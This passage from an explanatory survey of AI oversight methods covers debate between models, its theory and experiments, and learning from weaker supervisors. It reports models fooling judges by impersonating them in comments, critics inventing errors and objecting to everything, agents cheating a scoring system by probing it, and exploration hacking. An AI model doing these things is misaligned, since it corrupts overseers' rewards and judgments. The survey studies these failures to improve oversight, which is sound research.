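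If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 papers can support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 claims must be false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which are false, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance of hitting a false claim, slightly better than one in four.

Now suppose Alice claims that only 50 papers support the assumption. A single false claim would overturn the majority, and a random check might find it only one time in 50. If Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately under the new rules. So Alice has to look for an argument that would still hold if a few of its claims were wrong.

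Li and colleagues define "too sensitive" using *fractional block sensitivity*. Bob gives each part of the argument a weight, so that any set of parts whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all parts that meets this condition. With 66 supporting papers, Bob can give each a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. With 50, each needs a weight of 1, for a total of 50. Bob also uses the weights to decide how often to pick each part. The measure is equivalent to the stability number ρ in prover-estimator debate.

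Deciding whether a paper is correct may require another argument with 99 parts, and so on. Bob picks one part at each level, and a person judges only the last one. If the sensitivity is at most ρ at every level, a single run catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The table uses ρ = 4.

| Levels | Judgments needed to check everything | Minimum chance of catching a false answer in one run | Runs for a 95% chance |
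|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 1 in 16 | 47 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1 in 64 | 191 |

With three levels, 191 human judgments do most of the work of nearly a million.

The new rules also make honesty a *dominant strategy*, which works whatever the other player does. If Alice's answer is right and Alice can defend it with low-sensitivity arguments, honest play wins every run against any Bob. If the answer is wrong and Bob follows the sampling rule, enough runs will almost certainly expose the error, however Alice plays. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's strategy had to depend on Alice's. Li and colleagues argue that having a dominant strategy makes training easier, because neither model has to keep adapting to the other. Their guarantee also applies to each question separately, so good results on most questions can't make up for failures on a few.

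They also proved that no other rules can do fundamentally better while human judgment remains a *black box*, something that the rules can put questions to but can't look inside. Suppose there are three levels with a sensitivity of at least 4 at each. Any method that is right 95% of the time then needs at least

(1 − 2 × 0.05) × 4³ = 57.6,

or 58 human judgments. That is fewer than 191, but both numbers grow in proportion to ρ^d. The reason is that whichever judgments a method tends to ask for, there is some set of answers that would overturn the conclusion and that the method will probably never look at. This remains true even if Bob is honest and can see the entire argument.

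A better method would therefore need to use some information about how people reach their judgments. Li and colleagues think this is implausible, since it would require something like reading the program that a person's judgment runs on. They also wonder whether new rules could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

Because the rules are restricted to robust arguments, they are better suited to exposing a danger that a model can identify than to establishing that there isn't one. In the SmartVault, suppose Alice argues that nobody has tampered with the camera because nobody has used any of its hundred weaknesses. A mistake about any one of them would overturn the conclusion, so the sensitivity is 100, and three levels like this would take about a million judgments. The claim that someone got in through weakness number 9 is much easier to defend because only that weakness needs checking.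 Mathematical proofs also fail if a single step is wrong, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to Lean and keeping debate for arguments that combine a lot of uncertain evidence.

### Mistakes that the judge will predictably make

The theorems treat the human judgment at the end of a debate as the correct answer. If people make predictable mistakes even after hearing both sides, the models can learn to exploit those mistakes.

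Suppose only 49 of the 99 papers support Alice's assumption, but another 17 contain a statistical error that judges always miss, even when Bob explains it. Alice claims that all 66 support her assumption. The judge approves whichever of them Bob picks, so another thousand runs would not help. Bob may know what is wrong with the 17 papers, but his knowledge doesn't affect the reward. Alice has become a human simulator that predicts what a judge will believe at the end of a debate.

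A judge with a good average record is still vulnerable, because models play the game many times and win more often if they steer it towards questions that people get wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI does safety research, optimisation concentrates mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also argues that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. For instance, if the 17 papers all rely on the same faulty dataset, they shouldn't count as 17 separate pieces of evidence.

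Irving and colleagues saw part of this problem in 2018. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and Bob's best reply may start from facts that both models know but the judge rejects. The researchers suggested training judges, giving more weight to the better ones, taking majority votes, and identifying the questions that people can't judge. Majority votes reduce random mistakes but not mistakes that most people make. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists reliable human input among its assumptions.

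Irving has since called systematic bias "a big issue". Irving sees debate as a shortcut for a much larger process in which people would judge every branch of the argument. If those people share a bias, the larger process may give the wrong answer, and debate would reproduce that error even if it worked perfectly. Irving's example is that people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme might work, which is a problem because many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research.

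In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving proposed letting Bob overrule the judge on a small share of questions. Bob chooses which judgments to reject, subject to

probability that Bob rejects the judgment on a question drawn from μ ≤ ε,

where μ is some agreed distribution of questions. If both models have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive errors in that share of the judgments.

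This would work in the example if μ covered just the 99 papers and Bob could overrule 17 judgments. Alice's 66 papers would fall to 49, and the false claim would fail. But an honest Alice with 66 good papers would also lose, since Bob could overrule any 17 of them. True claims would need at least 67 supporting papers instead of 50. That might be acceptable if people knew that judges were wrong about at most 17 papers.

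They usually won't know, and it isn't clear which questions μ should cover. If it covers the questions people normally face, trained debaters may steer debates towards strange questions that make up a tiny share of μ, where judges could be wrong almost every time. A very broad μ has the opposite problem, according to a commenter on the post. All the judgments that matter to one debate may fit within Bob's allowance, so he could overrule every one of them and defeat an honest Alice. Developers could instead use the questions that debates lead to, which they can observe, but they would then have to assume that judges are rarely wrong about the questions the models have learned to seek out.

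The same commenter asked how anyone could set ε without knowing the right answers. One reply was to spend more on expert judgments where that improves accuracy, and another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. The second method bases the safety margin on how much the system can tolerate while remaining useful, which may have little to do with how often judges are wrong. Irving's proposal is a reasonable defence against a few errors in unknown places, but it assumes a limit on those errors and provides no way to establish it.

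Irving has also argued that theorems about debate should hold for any black box standing in for human judgment, because nobody can write that judgment down as a formula. This rules out some famous results. For example, a single untrusted prover can convince a fast judge of the answer to any PSPACE question by turning the judge's calculation into algebra, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this theorem is false when the calculation includes questions to a black box. Competing debaters can still convince the judge in that case, which is a good reason to use two models instead of one. But a theorem that holds for any black box also holds for one that gives wrong answers. It shows that debate can accurately report what the box would conclude, so it doesn't answer the objection about biased judges.

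### Debaters that know more than people

Irving, now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that none of the oversight methods people are applying is sure to work at scale. The first version of prover-estimator debate had already appeared by then. The rules that Li and colleagues found reduce the work of checking robust arguments, but they still reject the sensitive ones, including some that are correct.

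Irving also expects models' behaviour to shift when they pass human level, because people will no longer understand what they are rewarding. Evidence from weaker models may then be a poor guide. Irving says current models lose accuracy after a few turns of adversarial argument, while people can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points. A superhuman model would not have that weakness, so debates between today's models may not reveal the problems that would arise in longer, more skilful ones.

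## Debate: what the experiments show

The case for debate depends on Irving and colleagues' premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and researchers can test this premise on people and models. In the usual experiment, two debaters have something the judge lacks. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes the most common version, in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge hasn't. Each debater argues for one of two answers to a question about the story, and can show the judge quotations certified as genuine. The experimenters know the right answer, so they can count how often the judge picks it.

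The experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one person or model argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. Consultancy stands in for ordinary human feedback, where nobody argues back. The experimenters assign the consultant's answer, and it is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant would have 50% accuracy.

Hiding a story from the judge is a convenient but imperfect substitute for superhuman ability. Once a debater finds the right sentence, anyone can understand it, so the debate may succeed just by fetching evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage weakens when judges can see the passage, which suggests that fetching evidence explains some of the gains. In the earlier drone example, the person already has every laser reading but can't interpret them,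 so quoting the readings wouldn't help.

### The early results

Short debates between people, with one or two turns each, had not made judges significantly more accurate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues then hired competitive debaters from New York University and let them argue at greater length in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Human judges who had not read the story were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Many mistakes in consultancies happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Debate did not help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

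In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debates between models helped judges answer questions about stories they couldn't read. Model judges were right 76% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 48% when they had only the question. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%. A model that could read the story scored 92.5%. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but accuracy fell when a more persuasive consultant argued for one answer unopposed.

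Michael later pointed out that the model judge in that study believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which exaggerates the contrast. So in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a better-calibrated judge and trained the debaters by having them debate copies of themselves. The judge became about four percentage points more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Training consultants to persuade brought no such gain.

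The results were weaker when no text was hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But judges that saw a debate did little or no better than judges that answered the question alone, except when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Even then, letting the judge read the article worked better than debate.

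In another experiment, the model chose which answer to defend. A lone consultant was equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Adding an opponent made judges slightly less accurate when the model had chosen correctly and much more accurate when it had chosen wrongly. This is useful for training, because a judge who approves a model's sincere mistakes will reinforce them.

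### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Debate's advantage over consultancy may not prove much. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that it shows only that judges do better when they hear both sides than when, half the time, they hear only the wrong one. Their benchmark instead uses the formula given at the start to measure a model's incentive to tell the truth. This allows a comparison with a judge who gets no help.

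One experiment tested debate on 100 primary-school arithmetic problems. GPT-4o mini was the judge, the debaters were mostly stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some debaters had a calculator. Debate favoured the truth most. Listening to a single argument, which is roughly how ordinary human feedback works, was no better than giving the judge no help, and consultancy was clearly worse than both. Questioning the consultant seems to have made this judge easier to manipulate. The number of turns made no significant difference, though problems this easy may not need a long debate.

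### Judges who start out wrong

In the reading experiments, judges had no prior opinion about the story, but overseers often will have one about what they judge. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about unfamiliar science and technology, such as "mirror life" and supersonic aircraft. They designed the study so that about half of the judges began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, limited to three turns of 100 words each.

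Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy was about 50%. In debate, the honest debater therefore won people over more often than the dishonest one. But every question had two possible answers, so 57.6% is not far above chance. Groups of judges who combined their answers by weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Model judges gained less than human judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and most other settings showed no gain comparable to the human one. When several copies of a model discussed a debate, a correct minority switched to the majority's answer more often than an incorrect minority did. These results are a problem for training on millions of debates, which would require automated judging.

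People may also do no better with debate than they would by trusting the model's answer. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues described earlier, participants who read an argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only questioned the model and 75% for the model alone.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues removed two of the artificial features in earlier experiments. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, and nobody had to defend an assigned position. One model proposed a solution, and a second model, the critic, decided whether to agree with it. The table gives the share of problems each model could solve alone and the change in the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score, out of 100, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

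| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

The gap in solving ability doesn't explain the pattern, since the first two rows have almost the same gap. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairings that showed no benefit. They acknowledge that with five pairings this is a hypothesis. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from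 approving wrong answers. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable.

Letting a judge check claims may not help if it can make only a few checks. In one small experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about invented countries. The judge had no description of these countries but could ask another model whether a statement was accurate. A much smaller judge sided with the dishonest debater 18.6% of the time with no checks and 26.1% of the time with two. For a judge as large as the debaters, the figures were 1.9% and 9.4%. Sometimes the checking model wrongly rejected an honest claim. In other cases the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then trusted the rest of the argument. With 20 checks the larger judge made no mistakes, though the experimenter ran only 39 such debates.

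### Training models to win

The original proposal was for a training method, but most of these experiments only asked existing models to argue. By 2026 researchers had begun to train debaters with reinforcement learning on problems where they could measure the results.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not shown the correct answers and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and quickly passed it. In the baseline, one copy of the model, Alice, wrote a solution and the judge decided whether to accept it. In debate, another copy, Bob, criticised the solution first, and Bob received whatever share of the reward Alice did not.

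Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by adding comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included such comments. Alice's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With Bob present, accuracy stayed close to its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. This stability with Bob matters more than the two extra points, because on questions without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

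However, Bob did not become honest. The researchers had instructed Bob to confirm correct solutions, but attacking them earned more reward, and by late in training Bob rarely conceded. When criticisms had no length limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing very long ones. The researchers prevented this with a limit of 150 words or fewer, and think that without some such restriction, debate training probably leads to fooling the judge by default. When they used a weaker judge that could not reason before answering, Bob invented quotations and errors to persuade it. Letting Alice reply partly reduced this problem.

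*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a similar result with a bigger capability gap between debaters and judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Debate training made the proposer more accurate than consultancy training did, though in a single run. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the longer debates, the critic agreed with the solution, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

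In both experiments, training produced better solutions but less honest criticism. Developers who only want good solutions may accept this, since they can drop the critic after training. It is more worrying for overseers who rely on the critic to find what they have missed.

### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving outline one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The AI works in an offline data centre, which the company resets after each task. The paper defines honesty as giving correct answers, which this reference calls truthfulness. The argument has four main claims.

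| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as possible | Weak. Training runs settle down, but nobody can show that they settle on the best play. |
| A model that plays this well makes few mistakes | Theorems, which assume stable arguments and reliable human judgments. The experiments are mixed. |
| The error rate stays low once the model is in use | A reasoned argument that continued training will correct any drift. No debate experiment has tested it. |
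| A few mistakes can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting | A reasoned argument about the offline data centre. Also untested. |

The main gap in the first claim is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain winning strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument so that people don't learn about it. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out. The mathematics experiment also gives a more ordinary reason to doubt the claim. Both players had mostly stopped improving after about 40% of training, but Alice was still less accurate than a model trained on the correct answers.

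For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues suggest running trial debates on questions with known answers to measure how often human judges are wrong. Carro and colleagues' study is an early example, and 57.6% is far from the reliability the claim needs. The fourth claim limits the argument to settings where a few mistakes could not be disastrous. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong case from their sketch yet.

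### Honest debaters with other aims

Even if all four claims held, a debater might use true statements to serve its own aim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, where the bridge is unsafe and a debater can prove it in many ways. A debater that also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance can choose evidence that hints at it. The judge then reaches the correct verdict but also comes to believe that poor maintenance is to blame, which nobody debated.

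They prove a version of this for doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice estimates probabilities and Bob challenges any estimate that is too far off. Suppose the right figure is 75% and Bob can't reliably tell 75% from 76%. Alice can report 76% to hint at one thing and 74% to hint at its opposite. A single report reveals very little. But if Alice shifts every estimate by a small amount Δ over T rounds, the information revealed grows at least in proportion to

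Δ² × T,

until the judge's record of the debate contains most of what there was to reveal. Shifts below a certain size barely affect Alice's chance of winning.

Holland and colleagues' partial remedy is to let Bob also challenge Alice's average error over many rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out but a deliberate shift doesn't, so by averaging over 100 rounds Bob can catch a shift ten times smaller than he could in a single round. This requires more work from the judge, and it only addresses estimates that are consistently off in one direction. It would not stop a debater from choosing which true facts about the bridge to mention.

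### Whether a debate has revealed hidden knowledge

Debate is meant here to get a model to report things its judge could not have found out. The story experiments don't show that it can do this, because the judge could have read the story. In most of them the experimenters also told each debater which answer to defend, so a win is not evidence of what the debater believed.

Elasky and colleagues came closer. Their critic recorded whether it agreed with the answer before making any argument, which gives a rough measure of its own view. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 13% of the logic puzzles, yet it became much better at rejecting wrong answers after reading the critic's objections. It probably would not have reached many of those verdicts alone, but it could easily check an objection once the critic had raised it, for instance by comparing the proposed pattern with the puzzle's examples.

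Another test by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suggests that when confirming is harder, a model that can tell right solutions from wrong ones may still have trouble convincing a weaker model. They trained Bob, using the correct answers, to judge whether Alice's solutions were right, and Bob learned to do this accurately. But when they then rewarded Bob for convincing the usual judge of the truth, progress was slow. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.

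Michael and colleagues had already warned that debate might not extract everything the debaters know, since on some questions the best arguments on both sides could be too complex for the judge to follow. No experiment so far has shown a debater revealing a belief that its judge had no other way to reach or check. Such an experiment would be hard to design because the experimenters need to know the right answer to score the debate.

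## Learning from a weaker supervisor

Amplification and debate are meant to correct the overseer's mistakes before a model trains on them. Another approach is to train a strong model on the uncorrected labels, in the hope that it will learn what the overseer meant to label without also learning the mistakes.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were hopeful because the labels only need to show a strong model which question people are asking, not teach it the task, and labels that are often wrong might still do that. For example, a model that can write a complicated program probably already has some idea whether the program does what the user wanted.

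They had no superhuman model to supervise, so they put a small model in the overseer's place. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best score it could reach. Their measure of success is

performance gap recovered (PGR) = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

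Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 78%, and the ceiling is 90%. The student has recovered 18 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every experiment, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40% when the supervisor was nearly as strong as the student, and almost nothing when it was very weak. Students usually recovered about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the judgment RLHF depends on. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably work poorly on superhuman models.

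### Counting the copied mistakes

A student can also fit its labels by predicting what the supervisor would say. Burns and colleagues treat this as the human simulator, with a small model in place of the human. They had the correct answers, so they could count how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student repeated.

Of 100 yes-or-no questions from the example above, the supervisor gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Suppose the student gets 57 of those 60 right and 21 of the other 40, or 78 in total. It then agrees with the supervisor on 76 questions, the 57 that both get right and the 19 that both get wrong. A student that answered every question correctly would agree with the supervisor on only 60, while one that simulated the supervisor perfectly would agree on all 100.

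In the experiments, the student's rate of agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first, then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes, even within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. The research group EleutherAI says the approach depends on the student not being too good at predicting its training labels.

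Burns and colleagues reduced the copying with a *confidence loss*. (A loss is the error that training tries to reduce.) Instead of training the student to match the supervisor's label alone, they trained it to match

(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer,

with the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, the student's answer rounds to "true", and α is 0.75, the highest value they used. The target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student learns to answer "true" despite the label. They raised α gradually from zero, which gave the labels some time to establish what the question was.

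With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training when the two models were close in ability. It also requires knowing roughly what share of the answers should be "true", which is practical only for questions with a few possible answers.

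The confidence loss strengthens whatever answer the student already favors, so it should help less if that answer is a prediction of the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's verdict to the text of every question, so the student could easily copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This may be the paper's most important result for superhuman models, because they will probably have been trained on a huge amount of human writing and be very good at predicting human verdicts.

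### Why a student might drop a mistake

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked out when a student improves on its supervisor in a simplified setting, where the student is a linear model that fits its labels as closely as it can and has unlimited data. Measured in average squared error,

student's improvement = supervisor error the student can't represent − truth the student can't represent.

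So the student drops only the supervisor's mistakes that it can't express, such as those that depend on a feature it can't represent. A student that could represent everything would copy every mistake and wouldn't improve on the supervisor.

That would be a problem for superhuman models, but real networks are not linear and aren't trained on unlimited data. Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. They suspect that one model's errors are hard for another to learn. If so, the good results depend partly on the supervisor being a small language model, whose errors may be much harder for the student to learn than a person's.

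Other theoretical results also depend on the kind of mistakes in the labels. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) studied simple two-layer networks and found cases where the student's error shrinks with the square of the teacher's, so that halving the teacher's error quarters the student's. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) found that when a student starts with its own biases and learns from biased labels, training on those labels generally doesn't lead to the right answer.

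### Choosing which labels to trust

Much of the later work tries to remove bad labels before the student is trained on them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the teacher's activations whether the teacher's answer was right. They trained this network on one set of questions with known answers, used it to rate the teacher's labels on other sets, and trained the student only on the highest-rated labels. The table shows average results on general knowledge questions, with a teacher of one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student of 13 billion.

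| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1% |
| Student before training | 73.8% |
| Student trained on randomly chosen teacher labels | 74.7% |
| Student trained on the most trusted teacher labels | 80.9% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 81.2% |

PGR also has a weakness here. This student has a PGR of 0.81 before any training, because it starts out far better than its teacher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement over the untrained student. On that scale, random labels produced only 12% of the improvement that correct labels would have, while the trusted labels produced 96%.

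The filter worked less well when the format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It also learns what a reliable answer looks like from questions that someone has already marked correctly. If human overseers were the teachers, it could learn to spot the kinds of mistakes people later discover, but it would have no examples of mistakes nobody ever notices.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had used AI agents to search for better methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters as the teacher and one with four billion as the student. The task was again to predict which chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, with separate computing environments and a shared forum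 for results, then worked for five more days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

Some of the agents' methods are easy to understand. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of question and combines the teacher's label with the student's own answer, giving the label less weight where the teacher is more often wrong. Another keeps the half of the labels that best fit how the student already groups similar examples.

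Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two of the best methods scored 0.94 and 0.75 on a new task, checking mathematics. On another new task, checking code, the first scored 0.47, about double the score of the best human-tuned method, while the second made results worse. When the researchers applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's full training system, the result improved by half a point, which could easily have been chance.

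The agents also cheated. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so they changed one answer and inferred the correct label from whether the score went up. On coding problems they ran the code instead of using the teacher. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but could do this only because they had designed the task and knew what a legitimate solution would use. The search also relied on a score computed from correct answers, and no such score would exist for questions that no overseer can answer.

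### Training on easy questions

Overseers can avoid wrong labels by labelling only what they are sure of. In *easy-to-hard generalisation*, a model trains on easy questions with correct answers and then has to answer hard ones. The SmartVault's developers tried this when they trained the reporter on thefts by a clumsy AI.

Some early results were surprisingly good. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that a model shown examples of third-grade problems did almost as well on college problems as one shown college examples. But in chess, Burns and colleagues found that models trained on easy puzzles improved only on somewhat harder ones. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than without puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse.

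Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that earlier studies disagreed partly because they relied on people's ideas of what is hard. They instead used the results of thousands of models on six sets of questions, and fitted

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(question's difficulty − model's ability)).

They sorted each set into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap widened, and sometimes the trained model did worse than the untrained one. How hard a question was for models had little to do with its school grade or, in most cases, with the other human measures of difficulty. If that holds for the questions overseers care about, the ones they can label confidently may not be easy for a model, and nobody could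 tell from human difficulty alone how far the training would generalise.

The training method matters too. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that practice on small planning problems helped with larger ones under every method tested except plain fine-tuning on worked answers. According to Kordi and colleagues, a 2024 study found that models trained on easy problems did not necessarily solve harder ones, but that reward models trained on easy problems could judge harder ones.

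Even so, easy questions don't separate the direct translator from the human simulator. The exam results are mildly encouraging, since a model shown third-grade problems could have answered college questions the way a third-grader's teacher might, and it evidently didn't. But the model had seen people answer similar college questions in textbooks, so the exam was a much easier test than asking about a hidden theft that no person has ever recognised.

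### Telling the model how reliable its feedback is

The labels might also do less harm if the model knew how much to trust them. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, attach a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, they tell the model that its evaluator is better than any in training. In the SmartVault, the description might be "the evaluator sees one camera" or "the evaluator sees ten cameras" during training, and "the evaluator knows everything that happened" in the final question.

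In their first experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on political articles, each with one of four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each article came with a description of its slant. They then described the evaluator as unbiased, a description that appeared in no training example, and checked whether the model treated opposing positions evenly.

| Model | Even-handed responses |
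|---|---|
| Trained without descriptions | 49.8% |
| Trained with randomly shuffled descriptions | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct descriptions | 64.8% |
| Not trained on the slanted articles | 82.0% |

The descriptions recovered slightly less than half of the loss caused by the slanted training. Harris and colleagues point out that the untrained model never saw the biased data, so its score doesn't show how to learn from such data. The untrained model also refused to answer more often. Still, a developer who had the choice would do better to skip this training. Another Claude model graded the responses, and Claude had also written the training articles, so the grader may have favoured a familiar style.

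The second experiment more closely resembles having an overseer who rewards the expected answer. Qwen2.5 7B had to check whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. The prompt described the evaluator's "suggestibility", which determined how much reward the model received for agreeing with a wrong answer.

| Suggestibility in the prompt | Reward for correcting a wrong answer | Reward for agreeing with it |
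|---|---|---|
| 0% (only after training) | 1 | 0 |
| 33% (lowest in training) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 67% | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.5 |

With suggestibility set to 0% after training, false agreement averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. These appear to be shares of all problems. Only about half the users' sums were wrong, so the model trained without descriptions was agreeing with nearly every wrong one. But in three of the nine runs, the model trained with descriptions kept agreeing with users.

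The table shows why this was a fairly easy test. Whenever suggestibility was below 67%, training rewarded the model more for the truth, so the 0% setting only continued a pattern from training. Overseers who can't detect a hidden theft can't provide examples that reward the truth in this way, because every label would still reflect what people could see, however many cameras the descriptions mention.

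A model may also decide that the perfect evaluator doesn't exist, and answer as real evaluators would. Harris and colleagues are unsure how serious this problem is, though they expect a model to take the description of a perfect evaluator at least partly at face value. They also argue that people can describe how they give feedback more accurately than they can give the feedback they want. That seems right for known weaknesses like suggestibility, but people can't describe weaknesses that nobody has noticed.

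### When the supervisors are people

A small model's mistakes may be a poor substitute for human ones. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same number of mistakes but on different questions, such as random ones, the longest ones, or those the strong model got right most confidently. Students trained on these sets performed very differently. Random mistakes did little harm, but people share misconceptions, which a student can learn, like the mistakes in Friedl and colleagues' theorem.

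The students may also have had an unfair advantage, because their original training data probably included people discussing many of the same tasks. To address this, Burns and colleagues ran an experiment with image models that had learned only from unlabeled pictures. The supervisor, an older image classifier, was right 56.6% of the time. Its student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. So a weak supervisor can draw out knowledge that a model didn't get from human answers, though people could easily check the knowledge in this case.

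Checking is the harder problem because, as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out, nobody can directly measure how well training carries over to a task that nobody can judge. Li and Cai give a small mathematical example of two worlds with the same questions, supervisors' labels and students. In one world a student is worse than its supervisor, and in the other it is better. Without correct answers, no method can reliably distinguish the two worlds, however much unlabelled data it has.

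In Li and Cai's setting, a few correct labels are enough to choose between supervisors, and the number needed doesn't grow with the size of the student. Such labels are available where a program can check the answers, as Lean does for mathematical proofs, but there may be none for hidden thefts.

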